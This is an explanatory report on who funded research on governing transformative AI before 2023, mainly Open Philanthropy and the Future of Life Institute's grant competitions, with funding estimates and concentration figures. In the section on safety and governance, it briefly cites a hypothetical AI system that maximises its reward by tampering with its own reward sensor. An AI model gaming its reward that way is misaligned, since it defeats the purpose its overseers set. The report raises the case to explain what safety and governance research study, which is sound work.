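# Who paid for research on governing transformative AI before 2023, and why so few did

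## What the research was and who could have paid for it

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research on them. A small part of that research concerns AI powerful enough to cause harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Researchers ask what governments, companies and international bodies should do before such systems exist and once one looks close. Very few funders paid for this work before 2023. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some of the field's basic vocabulary comes from Open Philanthropy's staff.

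### Transformative AI and its governance

Open Philanthropy's term for AI on this scale is "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, introduced it in May 2016. Roughly, wrote Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which an AI technology passes if it fits any one of these descriptions:

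- AI systems that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could perform, without help and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

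Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain). A system that did nothing but read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough. The term doesn't imply disaster, and Karnofsky expected AI progress to have mostly good effects. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

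Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who moved from Yale to Oxford, used a less demanding definition in *AI Governance* (2018), the field's first broad research agenda. He called AI "transformative" if it could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He recognized that a wider term makes it easier to join the general conversation about AI, but also easier to lose sight of the most extreme outcomes. A wider definition also makes funding look less scarce, because more research meets it.

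Dafoe distinguishes governance research from the related technical field of AI safety. Safety deals with how to build AI, and governance with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Karnofsky's 2016 companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that learns by collecting rewards and might find that it can get the maximum by tampering with its own reward sensor. Designing a system that won't do this is safety research. Whether a company that fears a rival will take the time to do that design work, and who could make it do so, are governance questions.

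Advocacy is separate from research. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in the area, distinguished research from "practice and influence" in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Research is meant to find out what good governance would be, while practice and influence are meant to get companies and governments to adopt it. Until about 2017 people mostly called the research "AI strategy", and in a talk that year Dafoe was still calling for work on "AI grand strategy".

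The funder often didn't know which policies would help, which gave it a reason to pay for a lot of research before much advocacy. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might hand the lead to states with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated its effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it has a 40% chance of producing that benefit, a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. A modest chance of harm can therefore put off even a funder that accepts many grants achieving nothing.

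### What a grant bought

Dafoe asked readers of his agenda to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading AI laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory should do, whom it should tell, and what governments should have ready. He had four catastrophes in mind: totalitarian rule that surveillance and automated weapons make hard to overthrow, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors sacrifice them for advantage.

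Researchers had to break the problem of governing transformative AI into questions that a person could work on for a year or two. Under what circumstances would a state take control of AI research, or close it off from the world? If countries agreed to limit what they built, could outsiders check their compliance without seeing all their secrets? What would happen if many actors controlled advanced AI rather than one?

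Grants from the period show how much funders paid for work on such questions. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, gave Dafoe $276,000 while he was at Yale. According to its page *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), posted well after the award, the money was for work on Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, the prospects for verifying agreements, and the properties of AI that might guide how states approach it. Two gifts from Open Philanthropy in July 2017, together worth $299,320, supported Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. They covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and part of the cost of his move to Oxford, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University* grant page. Open Philanthropy also gave the economist Robin Hanson $277,435 over three years to study a world in which control of advanced AI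 is spread among many actors, ideally ending in a book. The largest of these awards was $1,536,222, listed in Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* entry for May 2017. Two law professors planned to use it to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops.

These grants mostly paid for people's time. A few hundred thousand dollars could fund a line of research for a year or more, so fairly small donors could afford to support work in the field.

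### The research groups

The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford was the oldest of the main groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, mainly with a gift from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. It studied the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and its budget in 2013 was about £700,000. The institute closed in April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes its closing statement, which described "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Oxford faculty that housed it.

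Dafoe's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), developed inside that institute. He said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that it had "almost a dozen" people. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanks three funders by name: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research.

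The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge researched dangers that could lead to human extinction, of which AI was one of several. In the United States, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small nonprofit think tank, in 2011. AI Impacts worked on forecasting and published a survey of AI researchers' expectations in 2016. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University in Washington, was the newest of these groups and the closest to government. Open Philanthropy paid for it from 2019, in part so that officials would get better advice on technological competition between great powers.

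Governance was only part of the work for several of these groups. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of the general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute supported governance, compared with 35% to 90% for AI Impacts and over 90% for the Georgetown centre. Any estimate of the field's total funding depends on guesses like these.

### Kinds of funder

A research group in search of money had several doors to knock on, and they opened at different speeds and on different terms.

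An individual donor can decide after one conversation and answers to nobody, so they can fund a strange subject if they like it. Bostrom's institute got its start from such a donor. But the money depends on one person's attention. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and by 2016, as Karnofsky noted, he was putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The other individual donors Karnofsky knew of gave less or cared about different aspects of the problem.

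Private foundations have endowments, staff and usually fixed programmes. They tend to move more slowly than a single donor and may turn away a subject that fits no programme, but they can fund a field for decades. In Karnofsky's view, philanthropy is best at backing a group for its leadership and mission and then waiting, without demanding immediate plans for impact. Muehlhauser offered a precedent from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on what would become of Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case to show that foundation money spent on policy research at the right moment can do enormous good, without claiming that AI resembled loose warheads.

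A donor may fund researchers through an intermediary. A regranter takes a donor's money and chooses the final recipients, as the Future of Life Institute did with Musk's gift, using a panel of expert reviewers. This reaches people the donor has never heard of, but it requires an application round. A donor adviser finds and assesses grants but leaves the final decision to the donor. In a pooled fund, many donors contribute money and appointed managers decide which grants to make. How speculative the grants can be under any of these arrangements depends on who is advising or managing and how much the donors trust them.

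Research councils are public bodies that fund academics, mostly through competitions in which other academics review the proposals. They have far more money than any of the donors above. But applicants have to fit their proposal to a call, wait for its deadline and satisfy reviewers from established disciplines, which is hard when their subject has no discipline of its own. Karnofsky found that some government funders were interested in the risks of advanced AI but appeared to operate "under heavy constraints".

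AI companies could move fast and had plenty to spend, but much governance research is about their own conduct. Dafoe expected questions to be neglected when the answers don't directly add to anyone's profit or power, and questions about rules for AI companies are a fair example.

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy was formally an adviser but in practice behaved like a foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. The arrangement began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project with the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent of GiveWell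 in 2017, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, when it helped pay for the grant competition that Musk's gift had started. That year its staff also wrote a short survey of who was working on the subject. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed Musk as the only funder. It also listed five organisations, of which two had budgets of about $1 million a year each and three were too new to have a budget figure. In 2016 Karnofsky made the cause a major priority, but at first he committed more senior staff time than money because he saw few projects ready for a grant. He knew of no other private funder of similar size except Musk.

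In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that "few philanthropists were engaged" when Open Philanthropy began. Both are executives of the organisation, which has an interest in being seen as early. The 2015 survey is better evidence because its purpose was to find out whether others were already addressing the problem. Open Philanthropy is the natural benchmark for other funders because it was the largest, kept funding the work year after year, and published its grants and its reasons for them, which few donors do. However, much of what is known about the other funders comes from Open Philanthropy's own searches.

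### Why few shared the focus

By 2020 many people worked on AI governance in the broad sense, but Muehlhauser had the impression that relatively few of them shared his interest in transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". The issues were speculative and lay beyond most actors' planning horizon. They also might be intractable until later, or impossible to forecast even in outline.

A ministry that plans five years ahead, or a foundation that wants results from a three-year grant, could reasonably have accepted Karnofsky's whole argument and still funded other work. Dafoe added an economic reason, which was that the harms would spread across borders and generations, so no single country or company had enough at stake to pay for preventing them.

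Muehlhauser also wrote that he would fund useful work whether or not the people doing it were interested in transformative AI, and he thought some of the work that had already helped came from people without that motive. A funder could therefore have supported relevant research, such as work on the security of AI systems, without using the term. Few people would have described their subject as Karnofsky did, but others were probably doing useful work too.

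## How much was spent, and from how many sources

Musk was the only large private funder that Open Philanthropy's staff could name in 2015 and 2016, but others also funded the work. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the mathematics of safe AI, raised $1,237,557 in 2014, before Musk's gift. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of MIRI's major donors and helped found two of the five organisations that the staff listed.

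The staff seem to have used "funder" to mean somebody with a programme that researchers could apply to, and Musk was probably the only one. About 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million in total, ten times what he had given. Open Philanthropy was paying into the same programme, and Karnofsky called Musk its majority funder. Researchers whom the programme's reviewers rejected therefore had no other programme of that size to apply to.

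### Farquhar's estimates for 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar (2017) tried to estimate total funding for the field in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He wrote it for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with given resources. The Future of Life Institute, one of the funders in his data, paid for the project.

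Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly irreversible outcome) from machine superintelligence. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share from its projects. He tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, which meant guessing how long they took to spend it. For the Future of Life Institute's grantees, he assumed no spending in 2015, 37% of each grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He assumed each company researcher cost $300,000, including computing. His 2017 figures are a forecast, which he called "a very loose guess".

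| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m | $2.14m |
| All AI safety work | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $9.09m |
| Strategy's share | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Strategy's share, leaving out companies | 46% | 36% | 30% | 31% |

Spending on strategy nearly tripled in dollars if the forecast was right, but its share of the total halved between 2014 and 2016 and then levelled off. Part of that drop comes from company salaries. Farquhar put company spending on safety at zero in 2014 and $1.6 million in 2016, and noted that several researchers had simply moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more. Without the companies, strategy's share still falls to 30%, mostly because the Future of Life Institute's grants had opened up technical research at universities.

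In describing 2016, Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20%, but in his table they grew by 16% in 2015 and 61% in 2016. Quoting the 20% therefore makes strategy look more stagnant than it does in his table. His broader point still holds, since technical spending grew by 98% in 2016.

Farquhar's "strategy" category also doesn't match governance closely. In 2014 nearly all of it was the Future of Humanity Institute's work on what he called macrostrategy, which covered much more than AI policy. By early 2017 that institute, with its new Strategic AI Research Centre, was still the only large group in the category. Dafoe's team at Yale was just forming, and Farquhar described groups like it as mostly paying low salaries or none. He left out near-term AI policy, along with computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. His figure is therefore too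 low for governance in the broad sense and too high for the governance of transformative AI alone.

Farquhar thought strategy lagged because of a shortage of people. How to train for it was less clear than for technical safety research, so he suggested that a university set up a master's or doctoral programme. He also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the current academic grants would run out. The MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre, about three times his forecast of the entire field's spending in 2017, but he left it out because its plans were still too vague.

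### Estimates for 2019 and after

The estimates for later years are much larger, and none of them separates money for governance from money for technical work.

In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd estimated that $40 million went to risks from AI in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million he attributed to effective altruism's donors that year. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because a single large multi-year grant can distort any one year's total, and then added a guess at what everyone else gave. He called the figures extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that itself received grants from Open Philanthropy.

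Farquhar tried to count money when researchers spent it, while Todd counted it when Open Philanthropy awarded it. The difference between Farquhar's $9 million and Todd's $40 million therefore doesn't show that spending quadrupled in two years.

*The Precipice*, a book by Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million, as cited in Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) put that year's spending at around $50 million, the top of Ord's range, compared with billions for making AI more capable.

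Hilton also estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. About two-thirds of them did technical research, which leaves roughly 100 people for strategy, policy research and advocacy together. Costs per person varied too much to estimate the governance budget as a third of $50 million. Farquhar estimated that a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost about ten times as much as before.

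McAleese built a yearly series from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds, and in January 2025 he extended it to the end of 2024. Grants rose by about $13 million a year on average. The yearly totals fluctuate because a multi-year grant counts entirely toward the year it was awarded, as with $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021. McAleese left out smaller funds, most individual gifts, academic grants and company spending, so he considered his totals conservative.

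For a figure on anything close to governance, then, there is only Farquhar's strategy row, and it stops at a forecast for 2017.

### Open Philanthropy's governance grants

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. In a footnote, he guessed how much of each grant went to governance, and these guesses are better evidence for the years after 2017. The grants are sorted below by year and by his guesses.

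| Year | Over 90% governance | 35% to 90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

Before 2020, Open Philanthropy never made more than three grants in a year that were almost wholly for governance. In 2020 it made 14. Several recipients received more than one grant, so the 22 grants went to about 14 people, groups or schemes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received four. The Wilson Center, also in Washington, received three, as did Dafoe's group, with one at Yale and two at Oxford. Most of the new recipients in 2020 were policy institutions with no particular history in existential risk, such as the RAND Corporation and the World Economic Forum.

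We can't infer much about dollars from the number of grants. Muehlhauser gave no amounts in the list, and his percentages were guesses that played no official part in budgeting. His lowest band, under 35%, is also wide. He put two Open Philanthropy grants to 80,000 Hours in it, $4,795,803 in 2019 and $3,457,284 in 2020, so the governance part of that $8.25 million could be anything from almost nothing to $2.9 million. The top of that range is nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy gave towards Dafoe's research at Yale in 2017.

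He also left out at least one grant, of $50,000 to AI Impacts in November 2020.

### How a few donors come to look like many

Moskovitz and Tuna funded a $50,000 grant to AI Impacts, whose researchers planned to use it to study strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the grant, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*, and the money went through MIRI. A list of AI Impacts' supporters could therefore count Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and MIRI as three separate sources, even though the grant came from one couple.

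Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded the Strategic AI Research Centre at Oxford through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar counted this money once, under the Future of Humanity Institute, but warned that regranting was so common that he might have counted other sums twice. He counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, spending at most about $130,000 each on average. But most of the money for technical research at universities came through the Future of Life Institute's programme, and so largely from Musk.

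Nobody can trace a pooled fund's grants to individual donors. In May 2021 one such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, awarded $6,917 for a research assistant at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to EA Funds' *May 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, the assistant was to help Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin draw lessons from COVID-19 for preventing global catastrophes. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income at about half. If that held in 2021, Open Philanthropy in effect paid about $3,460 towards an assistant it had not chosen.

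Tallinn's giving is a case small enough to work out exactly. In the second half of 2020, six assessors advised on a round of grants organised around him and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists three sources of money:

- Tallinn himself, with $2,705,000.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $650,000.
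- Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, with $250,000.

At face value Tallinn paid 75% of the $3,605,000. But McAleese describes the fund as mainly Tallinn's money too, and if all of its contribution was his, he paid 93%. (The round also covered subjects such as election reform, so neither figure is for governance alone.)

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies launched from the start of 2023 onward, one of them partly funded by Tallinn, but does not settle how much of their money was additional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source for most of the grants in its 2026 round. It is therefore no longer reasonable to treat that fund and Open Philanthropy as drawing on separate fortunes, as it was in 2020.

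### How concentrated the money was in 2019

Todd's figures suggest that Open Philanthropy provided roughly 75% of the 2019 funding for a group of causes that includes AI. He didn't publish a breakdown by donor for AI alone. The group also includes biosecurity, other global catastrophes, other long-term work, and effective altruism itself, including research on which causes matter most. Together these causes received about $120 million, and Todd guessed that $30 million of it came from outside Open Philanthropy.

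The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how few firms dominate a market, reflects every donor's share, whereas a single share doesn't show how the other donors divided the rest. The index is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would make the field equally concentrated. For example, four donors with a quarter each give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

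For 2019, Open Philanthropy alone contributes 0.75² = 0.56. If one person gave the remaining quarter, that adds 0.25² = 0.06, and the answer is 1.6 donors. If many very small donors gave it, that adds almost nothing, and the answer is 1.8. So on Todd's numbers, these causes had the equivalent of fewer than two equal donors, however the $30 million was divided.

Regranting barely changes Open Philanthropy's share. Todd meant his $30 million to exclude Open Philanthropy's money, but suppose he had counted the Long-Term Future Fund as wholly independent. The fund spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). If it spent a similar amount in 2019 and half came from Open Philanthropy, reassigning that $0.7 million would raise Open Philanthropy's share from 75% by about half a percentage point. The correction mattered a great deal in Tallinn's round, but here the regranted sum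 is small next to the $90 million that Open Philanthropy gave.

The guess that other donors gave $30 million matters much more. Open Philanthropy's share was 86% if they gave half that much, and 60% if they gave twice as much. Across that range, the equivalent number of equal donors rises from about 1.3 to 2.8.

McAleese's running totals, which cover only AI safety grants, provide a check on the 2019 figure of 75%. He lists about $336 million from Open Philanthropy, $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $32 million from the short-lived FTX Future Fund and $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's share is 78%, or 79% after excluding the half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that it had supplied. These totals run past 2022 and omit many smaller donors, so the close match with 75% is partly luck. It still suggests that the 2019 figure wasn't simply a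 result of including biosecurity.

Both calculations probably overstate Open Philanthropy's dominance because they leave out some donors. Todd excluded donors who didn't give in the name of effective altruism, since otherwise he might have had to include billions of dollars for pandemics and climate change. McAleese concentrated on the same group of funds. Neither calculation includes charities like the Leverhulme Trust, which Dafoe thanked by name. Funding for governance could also have been more or less concentrated than funding for AI safety as a whole, but no published estimate divides governance funding by donor.

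The result would have been different for a later year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went from about $5 million in 2020 to $20 million in 2021, according to a copy of its home page saved by Longterm Wiki. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute also received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, which McAleese excluded from his chart. Any measure of how concentrated funding was that year depends almost entirely on whether one counts the gift when the institute received it or when it passed the money on.

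## The Future of Life Institute's grants, from Musk's gift to Buterin's

The Future of Life Institute took in $201,329 in 2014, its first year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles the institute's tax returns. Two gifts then turned it into a funder. Elon Musk gave $10 million in January 2015, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in May 2021. About a third of the money awarded in the two competitions that followed Musk's gift went to policy and strategy. Almost none of Buterin's gift can be traced to governance research before 2023.

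### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

The first competition grew out of a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where 79 people discussed how to keep AI beneficial. Jaan Tallinn alone paid for the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). It produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter that more than 8,600 people signed, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered, and he agreed. According to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that helped organise the conference, most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, so governance was due a minority share from the start.

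The institute invited proposals for project grants, which were for individuals and small teams, and centre grants, which were for new research centres working on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants sent in first-round proposals. Expert reviewers chose which went on to a second round, and a panel met in late June to pick the winners. On 1 July, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, in *And the winners are…*.

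The Future of Life Institute gave the total as about $7 million at the time, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 awards itemised in its annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is the safest base for calculating shares.

### The rules of the competition

Musk's money for this round was capped at $6 million, and the institute kept the other $4 million for later. The $6 million had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. As Open Philanthropy explained in its account of the competition, this made it nearly impossible to spend the whole sum unless every project lasted three years. For example, if the panel gave $500,000 to one-year projects, it would have $1.5 million of the first year's money left for three-year projects. Those projects would cost another $1.5 million in each of the next two years, so total spending would be $5 million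 and $1 million would go unused.

The institute also capped at 15% the charge that universities usually add to research grants for buildings and administration. Some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their university. Then, on the advice of the AI experts who had reviewed the first round, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

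Small grants let a funder back more people, which has some appeal in a new field, but they make a long application harder to justify, especially for a professor who can get more money elsewhere. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly responsible and might help explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, though it never got to ask the people who had left. In the end, only 10 of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000.

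### What Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 bought

Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million. They settled on $1,186,000 at the panel's meeting, because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest. They thought Musk was unlikely to raise his contribution. Unlike his money, theirs did not have to be paid in equal instalments, so it could fund the shorter projects that his could not easily cover.

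Another reason was the field's reputation. These were the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy worried that good researchers who were rejected might not come back to the subject.

In a review a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Some of those might have been funded anyway, with smaller grants for other projects. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The review doesn't identify the eight, so there is no way to tell how much of Open Philanthropy's money went to policy.

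The contribution also gave Open Philanthropy influence over the choice of winners. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, ten of which advanced and four of which won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule. He later thought taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident it had been worth his time.

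Open Philanthropy's main criticism was that the institute was supposed to point out weak proposals as a partner while also raising money for them, which gave it a reason to make the whole batch look good. Before the second round, the institute wanted an early idea of how much Open Philanthropy would give, and gave it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They also thought the schedule was too compressed and the rules on eligible research were unclear, and they saw some risk in relying entirely on volunteers. They blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

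In its later review, Open Philanthropy added two complaints. The institute paid out multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that applicants might describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. It called the earlier problems minor next to the institute's strengths. The institute's staff read both accounts before publication, so the wording may be gentler than what people said in private.

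### The policy and strategy awards of 2015

Nine of the 37 awards were for policy, law, economics or strategy. The amounts come from the annual report, and the questions come from the project descriptions and the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | $1,500,000 | A joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy |
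| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Three expert workshops on how to keep autonomous systems safe and controllable |
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | $136,918 | How to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control" |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | $119,670 | How to divide safety work between near-term and long-term problems |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 | Who is liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or does harm |
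| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | $100,000 | Which steps could lead to superintelligence, and which actions would make it safer |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | How to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $49,310 | AI Impacts: when human-level AI might arrive, and how suddenly |
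| **Total** | **$2,348,190** | |

They received 35% of the money. Counting two borderline projects, one on a code of ethics for AI researchers and another on AI threats to the financial system, would raise the share to 40%. Excluding the Oxford centre from both their total and the overall total would reduce it to 16%.

The centre's grant raises the policy total, but the other policy grants were small. The six for individual research projects averaged just under $100,000, while the other 26 project grants, nearly all technical, averaged about $160,000.

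Most of these nine projects would have made sense to a funder with no interest in transformative AI. Asaro's, for example, started from shopping assistants and self-driving cars. Existing law has trouble with such systems because their makers can't always predict what they will do, and the systems can't be sued. Asaro planned a book that would explain what concepts such as intention and responsibility mean for a machine, and recommend rules to policymakers. Roff's subject was weapons, and Vardi wanted a calmer public debate about jobs.

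Only four of the nine were plainly about AI far beyond what existed in 2015: Bostrom's centre, Baum, Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts. Together they received $1,768,980, or 26% of the competition's funding. Excluding the centre, the total was $268,980, or 4%.

Baum proposed to analyze the risk from superintelligence with fault trees, which safety engineers use for reactors. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. Baum would draw one for the ways people might build a dangerous superintelligence, add possible interventions such as a government requirement for safety measures, and calculate how much each would reduce the risk.

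Cotton-Barratt planned to model how the timing of human-level AI should affect what funders pay for. They should fund direct work on safety now if it is close, but may do better to train people and develop theory if it is far off, since others can still take up the long-term problems later. Cotton-Barratt planned to compare these options under different guesses about timing and turn the results into advice for funders and policymakers.

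Open Philanthropy looked briefly at six of the policy and strategy projects, which it didn't name, and thought, with low confidence, that it would probably not have funded them itself. It put eight other grants in a separate group, for people and organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Some of the four projects on advanced AI may be among them. Still, an open competition with outside reviewers seems to have paid for policy research that the field's later main funder would have turned down, which is some evidence that having a second funder changed which research got done.

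### What became of two grants

The $1.5 million for Oxford paid to set up the Strategic AI Research Centre at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Spread evenly over three years, it came to $500,000 a year, a third of what Farquhar estimated the whole field of AI strategy spent in 2016. Other funders supported GovAI, which developed inside the same institute, but the grant probably helped make Oxford an obvious place for Dafoe to go.

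AI Impacts got about a thirtieth as much, $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that this grant, with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 and leave a little for workshops and the website. The project was then comparing the computing power of brains and supercomputers to estimate when hardware would be good enough to run something as complex as a brain. It was also collecting cases of sudden progress in other technologies to judge how likely AI was to make a similar jump. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, so the grant may well have supported some of that work.

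Across the whole competition, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended by the time of Open Philanthropy's review. It didn't separate technical from policy work. Many of the researchers would have published something in those years without the grants, so the totals are a weak measure of what the money achieved.

### The second round, in 2018

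The institute funded its second competition with part of what remained of Musk's gift. By then, Musk had turned to OpenAI. This time the institute limited the call to work on artificial general intelligence, with a stated focus on technical research "or other projects" that would help make AI beneficial and robust. Competition was stiffer than in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. Ten of them, about one in 18, won grants.

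The ten awards listed by Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, add up to $2,000,036. Two were for governance:

- Allan Dafoe's $276,000 at Yale, described earlier, which was the joint largest award of the round.
- $224,747 for The Anh Han at Teesside University, to study when competitors in a race to build AI would keep to a safety agreement. Han hoped to use the models to advise governments on when to regulate.

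Together they received 25% of the money, compared with 35% in 2015. But both were about advanced AI, so the share for governing transformative AI was about the same as in the first round. Much of the difference had come from projects like Roff's and Vardi's, which the narrower call excluded.

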